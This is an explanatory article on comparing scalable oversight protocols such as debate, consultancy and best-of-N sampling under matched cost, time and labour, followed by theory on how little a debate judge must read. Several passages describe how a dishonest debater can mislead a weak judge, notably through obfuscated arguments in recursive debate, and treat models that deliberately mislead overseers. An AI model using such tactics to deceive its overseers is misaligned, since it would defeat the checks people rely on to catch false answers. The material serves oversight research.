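# Fair comparisons of scalable oversight protocols: matching cost, time and labour against strong baselines

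## Oversight protocols and why unequal comparisons favour them

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems whose work the supervisor cannot fully check alone. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) discusses the problem for systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. A milder version arises whenever someone asks a model for work they could not have produced themselves, such as a legal opinion or a long program. The problem also affects training. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly, so a rater who misses an error rewards it.

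An oversight protocol is a fixed procedure that combines AI output with human or model effort and ends in a verdict on that output. The judge who gives the verdict is a person or, in many experiments, a weaker model standing in for one. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) distinguishes two purposes for a protocol, which can supply the reward in training or catch a false answer when the AI is in use. Both require model calls, reading and waiting. Whether a protocol is worth using depends on what simpler methods would achieve with the same money, time and labour.

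### One question judged four ways

Suppose a tenant with a 40-page lease wants to know whether the landlord may keep the deposit if the tenant leaves two months early. A language model has answered "no". A judge with no legal training has to decide whether that answer is right.

Under unaided review, the judge reads the lease and decides whether the landlord may keep the deposit. Under assisted review, the judge can also ask a chatbot any questions in any order, such as which clauses mention the deposit or what "surrender of the tenancy" means. Best-of-N sampling shifts most of the effort to the model, which answers the question N times, say eight, and gives its reasoning each time. A judge scores each answer, and the highest-scoring one is selected. In a debate, one AI debater argues that the landlord may keep the deposit and another argues that the landlord may not. They quote clauses and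 attack each other's readings for a fixed number of rounds, and then the judge picks a side.

All four methods end in a yes or a no, so an experimenter can compare their accuracy directly. But they use quite different amounts of human time and model computation. Unaided review might take an hour of human reading and no model calls. Best-of-eight with a model as judge takes sixteen calls, eight to answer and eight to score, and almost no human time. A three-round debate takes six speeches and a judge to read them.

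### Debaters and consultants

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) set out the original rules of debate. Two agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information, and one agent's win is the other's loss. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge does not have to survey every consideration about every destination, because each debater has a reason to raise the point that would defeat the other's case. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and his co-authors treat as an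 empirical question.

Later versions of debate vary the debaters' roles. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, assigned the two debaters opposite answers to defend over three rounds. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) set a critic against a proposer.

In consultancy, a single AI adviser argues to a judge, who may question it. Michael and colleagues (2023) introduced it as a comparison for debate in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. In assigned consultancy, the experimenter gives the adviser an answer to argue for, which is wrong half the time. In open consultancy, the adviser chooses its own answer. Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, proposed the open form as a stronger rival to debate, with an adviser trained to be as convincing as possible. Kenton and colleagues used "open consultancy" more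 loosely, without that training, for the runs in which the assigned answer matched the one the model gave when asked directly. In double consultancy, a baseline in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two advisers write their arguments separately and the judge reads both. This helps to separate the value of hearing two sides from the value of letting them answer each other.

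The choice between assigned and open consultancy changes the scores considerably. A judge who believes everything the consultant says is right 50% of the time in assigned consultancy, but 90% of the time in open consultancy if the consultant picks the right answer that often.

Kenton and colleagues also separate two reasons why a judge might need help. Under an information gap, the adviser can see material that the judge cannot. In the lease example, the debaters would have the document and the judge would see only the clauses they quoted. Under an ability gap, everybody sees the same lease, but the adviser is better at reading leases. An information gap is easy to create, since the experimenter only has to withhold a text, but it is artificial. Kenton and colleagues expect the lasting difference between people and superhuman systems to extend to reasoning, creativity and knowledge.

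The kind of gap affects how much a win over unaided review shows. A judge who has never seen the lease can do little better than guess, so a debate that beats this judge may show only that judges do better with extracts than with none of the text. The extracts must also be genuine, and Kenton and colleagues gave judges a tool that checked each quotation against the source. Under an ability gap, the unaided judge already has all the evidence, and the protocol has to supply reasoning that the judge can follow but would not have found alone.

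### Questions with known answers

To score any of these methods, the experimenter must know the right answer and the judge must not. Most researchers use a question set with an answer key. *Safetywashing* (2024) names two that are common in this field. GPQA contains graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry that a web search should not be able to answer, and QuALITY tests comprehension of long passages. GPQA suits the study of an ability gap, while QuALITY creates an information gap when the experimenter withholds the passage from the judge. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) adds collections of answers with their errors marked, so that an experimenter can check whether a judge found the actual mistake.

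Ajeya Cotra proposed a more demanding design, called sandwiching, in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). In this design, the model's ability lies between that of two groups of people. With medical advice, for example, people without medical training know less than the model, and clinicians know more. The non-experts try to get reliable advice out of the model by any technique they like, but without help from clinicians or, in the version Bowman and colleagues describe, from medical literature. The clinicians only assess the result at the end. Cotra stressed that no expert data should enter the training process. The design rehearses a future in which no human expert can check the model, and a method that relies on experts would not work then.

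Bowman and colleagues ran an early experiment of this type with a simpler design. They used an answer key instead of experts, and participants could only talk to the model, not retrain it. They also had to make sure that participants were less capable than the model at the tasks. For QuALITY, they did this by allowing only five minutes for a question about a story that ordinarily takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. On each task, one of the five participants still did far better unaided than the other four and also beat the model's best result. The researchers dropped both people from the analysis. The design arguably required this, since a participant who outperforms the model can't be used to test oversight of a stronger system. But as the researchers acknowledged, dropping them also made it harder to observe cases in which assistance fails to help.

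The upper layer, the human experts, is becoming a problem too. In the *FindTheFlaws* experiments, models sometimes outperformed the experts on a medical question set. Where that happens, the experts' verdict is no longer a reliable standard, and experimenters have to use questions whose answers they can establish some other way.

### What plain repetition achieves

Suppose a model answers two-option questions correctly 70% of the time. A researcher uses it to run a debate that takes nine calls: four speeches from each of two debaters and one verdict. The verdicts are right 85% of the time, so the debate appears to gain 15 percentage points over the model's single answer.

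Nine calls would also have paid for nine separate answers. Majority voting, which the literature also calls self-consistency, draws several independent answers and keeps the commonest. A vote of three is right when all three answers are right or when exactly two are:

$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784$$

For any odd number of answers *n*, each right with probability *p*, the chance that the majority is right is

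$$P(n) = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

With *p* at 0.7, five answers give 83.7%, seven give 87.4% and nine give 90.1%. Plain repetition with nine answers beats the debate by about five points. Seven answers would also have beaten it, and would have cost less.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, meaning that a wrong first answer doesn't make a wrong second answer more likely. Voting helps as much as calculated if a model has a 70% chance of being right on every question. But a model can also be right 70% of the time because it always gets the same 70% of questions right and the same 30% wrong. Its nine answers to each question are then either all right or all wrong, so voting leaves its accuracy at 70%.

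Real models fall somewhere between, and often nearer the second case than one would like. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families classify the logical relation between pairs of sentences, and measured how strongly their errors coincided. The number of effectively independent votes among *k* judges is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

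where φ̄ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. It came to 0.391, so nine votes carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. Repeated runs of one model can be more alike still. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), which used models to predict how individual people would vote, Claude gave the same prediction in all five runs for more than 99% of them. An experimenter therefore has to run the vote on the actual questions, since the formula may promise far too much.

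Even with correlated errors, voting can be enough to reverse a result. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, reworked published figures for 14 pairings of a model with a benchmark. On average, a single run was right 67.0% of the time, a debate among five agents 71.5%, and a vote over five answers 74.7%. The vote used the same five agents' answers from before the debate, so it necessarily took less compute. These agents were debating to improve their own answers, not to persuade a weaker judge, but comparing the debate only with a single run repeats the mistake in the worked example, because it leaves out the vote on the agents' initial answers.

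A comparison can be conclusive even if the budgets don't match exactly. Under the rule that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proposes, a protocol is credited with a gain only if it beats a rival that used at least as much of the resource being compared. A rival that does at least as well with no more of that resource is enough to rule out the gain. The rival can be a vote, or a single model that uses the same computation for one longer chain of reasoning. Tran and Kiela (2026) found in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* that a single model given the whole reasoning budget generally matched or beat debate and other group arrangements.

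A fair objection to using majority voting as a baseline is that it trusts the model's answers. If a model is systematically wrong or deliberately misleading, further answers repeat the fault, and oversight protocols are supposed to handle this situation. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues point out that always believing the model would beat protocols with weak judges today, because current models mostly tell the truth, but would provide no oversight. The objection is a good reason to report separately how a protocol does on questions the model gets wrong, but not to leave out majority voting. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, argue that researchers should test whether a protocol outperforms simple deference to the model, and a protocol that fails that test has yet to justify its cost on ordinary questions.

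### Other sources of inequality

Comparisons can be unequal in more than model calls. A judge who spends twenty minutes on a debate and five on the unaided question has had four times as long to think, regardless of what the debaters contributed. Higher pay, or a bonus for right answers, may attract more careful judges or make the same judges more careful, an effect that Recchia and colleagues describe as understudied in this setting. The baseline may also be handicapped, for example when a consultant is assigned to argue for the wrong answer half the time or an unaided judge cannot see the text. If a researcher refines the debate prompts for weeks but writes the baseline prompt in an afternoon, the result partly reflects that difference in effort.

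An unfair comparison can be hard to spot when the missing baseline is one of the protocol's own components. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, let a stronger model overrule a weaker model's majority vote on competition mathematics. This improved the results of the weakest of their three models at some settings, but a vote over the stronger model's eight answers alone did better at every setting, without the sixteen answers from the weaker model.

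Tuning can also put the protocol at a disadvantage. Kenton and colleagues suspect that standard fine-tuning favours direct answers, because developers choose training methods partly by how well models score on question-answering benchmarks, while models are seldom trained to judge debates. They suggest training the judges on debates, which would add to the protocol's cost.

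## Counting what a protocol costs in time, inference and labour

An experimenter can record everything a protocol uses, from the training of its judges to the hours that went into its prompts, in a ledger worked out per judged item, meaning one question that ends in a verdict. In money, an item costs

$$C = \sum_i w_i m_i + \sum_j p_j T_j + \frac{F}{M}$$

People of skill grade *i* spend *mᵢ* minutes on the item, and each minute costs *wᵢ*, including any platform fee. *Tⱼ* is the number of tokens of type *j*, and *pⱼ* is the price of one. Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write, and developers usually charge less for input tokens, which a model reads, than for output tokens, which it writes. *F* is the fixed costs, which a team pays once, of training the judges, writing the prompts and training the debaters. *M* is the number of items over which the team spreads those costs.

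Studies should list labour separately for each skill grade because the same sum can buy very different work. Ten minutes from a property lawyer at $180 an hour costs $30, and so do two hours from a crowd worker at $15 an hour. If a study reports only "$30 of labour", readers cannot tell whether the protocol works without lawyers.

Wall-clock time, which runs from question to verdict, needs its own line. Two steps that run side by side both cost money, but they delay the verdict only by the longer of the two. The elapsed time *L* is therefore the length of the slowest chain of steps:

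$$L = \max_{c} \sum_{s \in c} t_s$$

Here *c* is a chain in which each step has to wait for the one before it, and *tₛ* is the duration of step *s*. Suppose every model call on the lease question takes 20 seconds. In best-of-eight, all the answers can be generated in parallel and then scored in parallel, so the result is ready after 40 seconds. The six-speech debate makes fewer calls, but if each speaker replies to the last, the speeches take two minutes before the judge reads anything. Delay can rule out an otherwise cheap method. For example, the model debate in *Multimodal Collaborative Debate for Zero-Shot Time Series Reasoning* (2026) cost about three cents per item but took 71 seconds.

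### Pricing the tokens

*Routing Beyond Task Categories* (2026), a study of how to choose a model for each question, uses separate token prices for new input, storing input with the provider, reusing that stored input in a later call, and output. Output includes the reasoning a model writes before its answer. The study also counts the tokens used by failed and repeated requests, and it keeps one-time setup separate from the cost per question.

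A simpler version with one price for input tokens and another for output tokens is often enough. *Can AI Scientists Coordinate at Runtime?* (2026) costs its runs at the September 2026 peak rates for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which were $1.32 per million input tokens and $3.96 per million output tokens. Suppose the lease in the debate runs to 20,000 tokens and each of the six speeches to 500. Each debater rereads the lease and all earlier speeches before speaking, so together they read 127,500 input tokens and write 3,000 output tokens. At those rates the debate costs about 18 cents, of which about 17 cents is for input. Long reasoning before each speech would raise the output share.

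Because so much of the bill is for rereading, storing the text saves a lot of money. Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens for stored input on Claude Opus 5.5, which is 5% of the standard price. At the standard $4, six readings of the lease cost 48 cents. If the first call stores the lease for five minutes, at 1.25 times the input price, and the other five reuse it, the total falls to 12 cents. A human judge may need more than five minutes to think between rounds. Storing the lease for an hour, at twice the input price, brings the total to 18 cents. Best-of-N sampling also rereads the same text many times, so an experimenter who uses storage for one method has to use it for the other.

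The cost of an oversight protocol should include the judge, even when a model stands in for a person, because the judge's verdict is what the protocol produces. It should not include checking verdicts against an answer key, which nobody would have in real use. The DeepSeek cost figures in *Can AI Scientists Coordinate at Runtime?* exclude the charges for GPT-5.5 as an external judge, which is reasonable when a judge only marks the results of an experiment.

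### Equal at one wage, unequal at another

In this invented example, four methods answer the same question. Excluding fixed costs, each costs $20 at a wage of $60 an hour.

| Method | Human minutes | Inference | Cost at $30 an hour | Cost at $60 an hour | Cost at $120 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided review | 20 | $0 | $10.00 | $20 | $40 |
| Assisted review | 19 | $1 | $10.50 | $20 | $39 |
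| Debate | 15 | $5 | $12.50 | $20 | $35 |
| Best-of-N sampling | 5 | $15 | $17.50 | $20 | $25 |

A trial with these budgets would match costs for a team that pays its judges $60 an hour. A team that pays specialists $120 an hour would be comparing a $40 method with best-of-N sampling at $25. To match costs at $40, it would have to spend another $15 on inference for best-of-N, enough to double the number of samples. At $30 an hour, the order of costs reverses and unaided review is the cheapest of the four methods.

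Token prices can change a ranking in the same way. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a large evaluation of AI agents, identifies the models on the Pareto frontier, meaning those that no other model beats on accuracy without using more tokens or money. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier in three of eight benchmarks when usage was measured in tokens, but in only one when it was measured in dollars, because its tokens were expensive. Measuring time instead of money can also change which systems rank best. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026), the systems with the best trade-offs between performance and cost include DR Tulu and o4-mini-deep-research. Neither is on the list for performance and time, which includes Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead.

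For this reason, a study should report minutes by skill grade, tokens by model and type, and elapsed time alongside the cost in money, and give the date of its price list. Readers can then substitute their own wages and prices. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) does this with incomplete records. The project took about ten weeks, roughly 90% of which was spent waiting for computing jobs to start or finish, and used about 2,400 hours of GPU time (GPUs are the processors that run and train such models). Nobody logged the tokens systematically, so the study gives a labelled estimate of tens of millions. Even a rough count like this remains useful after prices change, when a dollar figure would be out of date.

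### Three ways to match

An experimenter can fix the budget and compare accuracy, fix the accuracy and compare budgets, or trace accuracy over a range of budgets.

Fixing the budget suits a team that knows what it can spend. *PrimeScientist* (2026), which tests an AI system for automated research, gave each method a million tokens per task in one of its comparisons. The system uses a substantial share of its tokens on planning, which left fewer for trying out ideas. Matching only the number of attempts would have left the planning tokens uncounted. Matching debate with best-of-N sampling by number of calls raises the same problem, because a debater's call may involve much more reading than a call for a single answer.

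A fixed budget also constrains a protocol's design. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) models a person who checks an AI's claim over several rounds with a fixed total of effort. If the person divides the effort equally, each extra round leaves less for every check and gives a true claim another chance to fail. In the paper's numerical example, a review that meets the required error rates can have at most four rounds with a budget of 20 units of effort, and at most ten with 180. A debate designed for an hour of the judge's time may therefore do badly in ten minutes, when a shorter one would have done better. To compare methods fairly at a small budget, the experimenter has to adapt each method to that budget.

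Fixing the accuracy is more natural when an outside body, such as a hospital or regulator, sets the required standard. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 AI systems this way on 750 clinical audit questions, such as whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave a confidence level with each answer. Answers above a threshold were accepted automatically, and a human reviewer was to handle the rest. The team used half the cases to choose the threshold that met the standard with the least review, then tested that threshold on the other half.

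GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To qualify at a target of 76%, however, GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2% of cases to human review, about a third more than Sonnet 5's 29.6%. Sonnet 5's stated confidence was a better guide to which of its answers were wrong, so a larger share of its reviews went to cases that needed them.

Both systems met the same requirement, but their estimated reliability differed, at 82.8% with GPT-5.4 and 85.6% with Sonnet 5. Both figures were well above the target, partly because the team chose thresholds with a five-point safety margin and partly because a threshold can only fall between confidence levels that a system actually states. This limit on thresholds can add a lot of review. Qwen-3.7-Plus was as accurate as MiniMax-M3 and its confidence was more informative, but it needed 61.9% review against MiniMax's 33.9% because its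 nearest usable threshold overshot the target by 11 points. Chatrath and colleagues conclude that comparing systems over the full range of targets is fairer than comparing them at a single target.

A more serious limitation for the study of oversight is that they assumed a 90% success rate for reviewers instead of measuring it. They also calculated how low this rate could fall before a system no longer qualified, which was 80.5% for GPT-5.4 and 67.7% for Sonnet 5. This is a sensible way to handle an unknown, but a trial of an oversight protocol can't use the same approach, because it has to find out whether reviewers can correct a capable system's mistakes.

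To convert the share of cases reviewed into a cost per case, the simplest version of Chatrath and colleagues' formula multiplies the share by the price of a review and adds the cost of running the system. If a review cost $20, reviews would add $7.84 per case for GPT-5.4 and $5.92 for Sonnet 5, so Sonnet 5 would lose its advantage if it cost $1.92 more per case to run. The formula also assumes that all reviews take equally long, a simplification that Chatrath and colleagues make but do not require.

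*The Last Human Gate* (2026) uses made-up figures to show how badly that simplification can mislead. It starts with a workload that occupies 140 full-time staff and divides it into ordinary cases and exceptions. With the same division, the number of staff required afterwards ranges from about 44 to 169, depending on assumptions such as how much effort each kind of case still takes. In one calculation, exceptions make up 18% of cases but 69% of the labour, because each takes 36 hours and an ordinary case takes 3.6. A threshold like the one in the clinical study is meant to select doubtful cases, so its reviewers may well face a similar imbalance.

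### Accuracy over a range of budgets

Measuring accuracy at several budgets takes more work, but it shows where one method overtakes another. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (2026) treats human input as the scarce resource and compares rules for choosing which cases a person should see, with review budgets of 5, 10, 20 and 50% of cases. One rule estimates where the person's view would improve the decision. It beat a simpler rule at every budget in one setting, led or tied at most budgets in another, and had no consistent advantage in a third, which was chosen as a negative control. A trial at 20% alone could not have shown whether an advantage held at other budgets.

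With a curve, an experimenter can also compare methods whose costs never match. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024), which argued that agent evaluations should control for cost, points out that a team can always mix two methods. Suppose one method costs $10 and is right 70% of the time, and another costs $30 and is right 90% of the time. A team that assigns each question to one of them by coin toss will be right 80% of the time at an average cost of $20. A protocol that costs $20 must therefore beat 80%, even if no single rival costs $20. On a graph of accuracy against cost, the standard for any cost between $10 and $30 is the straight line between the two rivals.

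Higher spending often improves accuracy only slightly. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, the most expensive model was on the accuracy-cost frontier in only one of nine benchmarks, and one pair of results differed ninefold in cost but by only two percentage points in accuracy. An oversight protocol tested only at its most expensive setting may look like worse value than it is, because a cheaper setting might have done nearly as well.

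If debate costs $5 more per item than assisted review and is right more often, curves of accuracy against cost don't settle which to use, because that depends on what a right verdict is worth. *The Stochastic Gap* (Pal and Bhattacharya, 2026) handles this for automated business processes by adding a penalty for each error the system makes on its own. An oversight trial would have to extend the penalty to errors by human judges. If a wrong verdict costs $200, an improvement of five percentage points saves an average of $10 per item, which justifies the extra $5. At $50 per wrong verdict, the same improvement saves only $2.50, which doesn't justify it. The penalty depends on the use, so experimenters should publish accuracy and cost separately and let readers combine them.

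### Costs that studies tend to miss

Training annotators can cost more than paying them to annotate. In *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (Cen, Li and colleagues, 2026), trained annotators criticised and corrected video captions that a model had drafted. This took 15 minutes per video, the same as crowd workers took to write captions from scratch in a pilot study, and the finished captions were nearly four times as long and much more accurate. But the time per video doesn't include training, and a new annotator typically needed one and a half to three months of paid training to reach 90% accuracy on the team's tests. Cen and colleagues call this training the largest single cost of the project and the main reason they stopped at about 4,000 videos.

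Their pay scale shows how small the visible part of the cost can be. Annotators earn $30 for ten videos, with deductions for mistakes and a $5 bonus for very accurate work. The reviewer who checks their work earns $15 to $35, depending on how much there is to correct. At every level of accuracy, the two payments total $50, or $5 per video.

How much training adds to that depends on *M*. If two months of training meant 320 paid hours at $60 an hour, *F* would be $19,200 per judge. That is 19 cents per item over 100,000 items, but $19.20 per item over 1,000, which is nearly the whole cost of an item in the invented example. Researchers running a small trial of a protocol meant for wide use should therefore report *F* and *M* separately. Dividing *F* by the few hundred items in the trial would make the protocol look far too expensive, while dividing it by a hoped-for million would make the training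 cost look negligible. If debate saved $2 per item over its rival, it would take 9,600 items to recover the cost of training one judge.

Fixed costs cancel out when both methods share them. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, paid $416, a quarter of it platform fees, for people to label 5,000 German TikTok comments for hostility to immigrants. GPT-5.2 labelled 25,974 comments for $28. They left the cost of writing the guidelines out of both totals because the model's prompt reused the human guidelines word for word. Debate prompts and instructions for unaided judges seldom overlap this closely, and when they don't, the hours spent on each belong in *F*.

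Discarded work is easy to overlook, but it raises the price of the work that remains. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, Hartmann (2026) asked people and models whether the word "they" in Reddit comments was plural, generic or singular. Crowd workers cost $40.98 per 100 labels, but Hartmann had to disregard 23 of the 41 workers for poor work and still pay them, which raised the price to $93.33 per 100 usable labels. Local students, at $68.75, were therefore cheaper than crowd workers once the discarded labels were counted.

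Hartmann also calculates the price per 100 correct labels, and the crowd workers are again cheaper, at $59.82 against $85.13. But the $59.82 is the original $40.98 divided by the whole crowd's 68.5% accuracy, so it counts correct labels from people whose work the study had thrown out. Nobody could buy only the correct labels without already knowing the answers. For an oversight trial, cost per usable verdict is the better measure, with accuracy reported alongside it.

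Labour also includes the time people spend keeping automated systems running. In the ten-week research project, a person spent one to two hours a day during active phases watching for breakdowns and restarting the agent. If all fifty working days had been active, that would be 50 to 100 hours, or $3,000 to $6,000 at $60 an hour. Debates run by models also stall and need restarting, and the person who restarts them is rarely one of the listed judges, so counting only judges' hours usually misses this work.

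Finally, the price of a model call may differ from the cost of providing it. Hartmann declines to give a dollar figure for the models, arguing that AI companies sell their services at a loss and that a university running models on its own machines would have paid more. Hakimi and colleagues ran a second model on their own hardware, and for that model GPU-hours replace the price per token. Prices also vary with how a customer buys. Anthropic charges 10% more on recent models to keep the computation in the United States, and gives a discount for requests sent in batches. But a batch can be slow or fail. One in *Routing Beyond Task Categories* stalled after 37 of 60 answers, and the researchers used a full set of ordinary requests instead. The list price is the right number for a team deciding what to buy this year, but a poor basis for claims about which method is inherently more economical.

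### When matching is unnecessary

Some studies test only whether a protocol can work. If unaided judges stay at chance on a type of question however long they take, and judges of a debate do not, the debate has achieved something that more unaided time would not have. This supports only the claim that debate can work, since a method that takes less time, inference or labour might work as well. The ten-week project likewise presents evidence that an agent carried out the research, but does not claim that the agent was cheaper than a human researcher.

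In other settings only one resource is scarce. A hospital with two specialists and ample computing may want the most accurate verdicts that ten specialist minutes can produce. The trial should then match specialist minutes exactly and let the number of tokens vary. The ten minutes should include any time specialists spend training other judges or writing guidelines. Otherwise the protocol will appear to save specialist time that it has only moved to those tasks. Experimenters should still record the number of tokens used, because another hospital may have less money for computing.

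Inference costs do fall, but that is a weaker reason to ignore them than it seems. *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 outperformed its predecessor at a third of the price per token, with input priced at $5 per million tokens. Input for the newer Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million.

 

Cheaper inference helps every method that uses it, however, and helps most where inference accounts for most of the cost. If token prices in the invented example fell to a tenth, then at $60 an hour unaided review would still cost $20, assisted review would cost $19.10, debate $15.50 and best-of-N sampling $6.50. Expected price falls are therefore a fair reason to discount inference when comparing a protocol with a person working alone. But best-of-N sampling would gain more than debate from the same fall, so a comparison between those two still has to match tokens.

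## Theory on the judge's workload and on the right rival

Human time is typically one of the most expensive resources in a debate, so theorists have asked how little of it a judge could need. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines the debate query complexity of a yes-or-no question as the smallest number of bits a judge must read to decide it correctly every time. The count includes bits from both the question's input and the debaters' messages, and the judge can choose each bit based on the earlier ones. The rules must allow the honest debater to win whatever the other debater does. The definition doesn't limit how much the debaters write.

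### Checking one step in a million

Their main technique, cross-examination, works for any question that a circuit can answer. A circuit is a network of gates, each of which turns two bits into one by a simple rule. An AND gate, for example, gives 1 only if both its inputs are 1. Suppose one debater, Alice, claims the circuit's final output is 0, and the other, Bob, claims it is 1. Everyone knows how the circuit is wired.

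1. Alice writes down the value of every gate.
2. Bob either accepts the list or gives the number of one gate whose value does not follow from its two inputs. If the list itself ends in 1, Bob can point to the final gate.
3. The judge reads the number of that gate, the value Alice gave it and the values of its two inputs, and checks them against the gate's rule.

If the true output is 0, Alice can write a correct list, and any accusation Bob makes will fail the judge's check. If the true output is 1, a list with no errors has to end in 1. Alice must therefore either admit the 1 or write a false value somewhere, and Bob can point to it. It takes log₂(*s*) bits to name one of *s* gates, and the judge reads three more, so the debate query complexity of a question *f* is at most

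$$DQC(f) \le \log_2(s) + 3$$

For a circuit with 2²⁰ gates, the judge reads 20 + 3 = 23 bits. Alice writes 1,048,576 values, and Bob has to search them for an error. If the circuit doubles in size, the judge reads one more bit and Alice writes about a million more values.

Cross-examination therefore moves work from the judge to the debaters, so a debate that requires almost no work from its judge can still lose an equal-budget comparison. Suppose each gate were a reasoning step that takes 20 tokens to write. At the September 2026 peak rates for DeepSeek V4 Pro, Alice's list would cost about $83 to write and another $28 for Bob to read. The same $111 could pay a person $60 an hour to work on the question unaided for nearly two hours.

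Alice can write much less in a second protocol from the same paper. The debaters start at the final gate and take turns choosing which input to follow back, until they reach a bit of the original question, which the judge looks up. The judge reads one bit for each layer of the circuit, plus one. A balanced circuit with about a million gates has only 20 layers, so the judge reads 21 bits and the debaters write 20. But to choose the right branch, a debater has to know the values of the gates further back, so the protocol removes most of the writing but not the computation. It also suits only shallow circuits, since the judge would have to read 1,001 bits for a circuit with 1,000 layers.

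Cross-examination can shorten other debates too. If a judge would need a computation of *m* steps to assess a debate, Alice can carry out that computation for the judge, and Bob can dispute one step of it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this method to prove that, for an input of length *n*, the judge only has to read a number of bits proportional to log *n* for any problem that debate can efficiently decide. They also prove that the judge must read at least log₂(*n*) bits if the answer can depend on every bit of the input.

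For an input of a million bits, that minimum is about 20 bits. The paper concludes that the judge needs roughly 20 bits however complex the problem is, which is too optimistic because the proportion can vary with the problem. If the circuit has *n*² gates, the bound above gives 43 bits, and Alice has to write about a trillion values.

Bits are also a poor measure of a person's time. In the lease example, the disputed step might be whether a clause on early departure overrides the clause on deposits. The judge's answer is a single bit, but a judge with no legal training may need ten minutes to understand the question, so an experimenter still has to measure the judge's time.

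### When the judge can be wrong

The proof assumes that the debaters are all-powerful, so that Bob always finds the error, and that the judge never misreads the disputed step. The verdict rests on that single check, so a judge who gets 10% of disputed steps wrong will give the wrong verdict in 10% of disputes. Asking several judges about the same step would reduce the error but would take several times the labour.

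Wrong verdicts may do more damage when developers use debates for training. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) models debaters that must learn the right answers from a series of verdicts. It constructs problems on which the best learner would make *d* mistakes if the judge never erred, but on which *k* wrong verdicts lead to a number of mistakes proportional to *d* × *k*. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, *k* wrong labels lead to about *k* mistakes plus a term that grows more slowly. Debaters are worse off because they never see the true answers. These are worst cases, and real training may go better, but they are a reason to spend part of the human budget on more reliable verdicts.

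### The debaters' own computation

The original theory of debate, from 2018, allowed the honest debater an exponential amount of computation. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) reduces this to a realistic amount. For a task of *T* steps, some of which call for human judgement, the honest debater's work grows in proportion to *T* log *T*, even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays fixed however long the task is. The debaters must predict what people would say at each step, but only the judge's questions use human labour.

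A fixed number can still be large. One example in the paper is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice excludes a study and estimates a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, the judge asks human raters, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75%. The number of ratings grows with *K*², where *K* measures how much the final answer can shift when people's answers shift. *K* is 1 if a change of one percentage point in people's answers can change the probability of the final answer by at most one point. With *K* at 1, the protocol as written requires about 20 million ratings of the disputed step. The researchers' computer-checked version of the theorem has different constants, and people writing such proofs rarely try to find the smallest ones. The theorem describes how the number of ratings grows, but nobody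 can use it to budget for them.

Doubly-efficient debate also requires Alice to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could check. Recursive debate avoids this. Alice splits a claim into parts, Bob picks one to dispute, Alice splits that part again, and so on until a part is small enough to judge. However, Alice can exploit the splitting. Suppose she falsely claims that a very large number is prime, divides the smaller numbers into ranges, and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. Both debaters can run a fast test that shows the number is not prime, so they know one range must contain a factor. But no one knows an efficient way to factor such a number, so Bob can't tell which range to dispute. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument.

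In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) make Bob's task easier by asking him only to estimate the probability that each part is true. Alice picks a part where the estimate looks wrong and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part. The last estimate is compared with a human judgement. If one of *q* parts is false and neither debater knows which, Bob can give each part a 1/*q* chance of being false. Whichever part Alice picks, the estimate will probably be off by only 1/*q*, so she gains little from knowing that one part is false.

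Bob's computation is comparable in size to Alice's only if each split has few parts. The bound on its size includes the factor *q* × 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of parts. This factor is 128 for two parts and more than ten billion for ten. The guarantee holds on average over questions, not for each one. An honest Alice may lose with a correct argument unless it is stable, meaning that tiny changes in the probabilities of its parts do not alter its conclusion.

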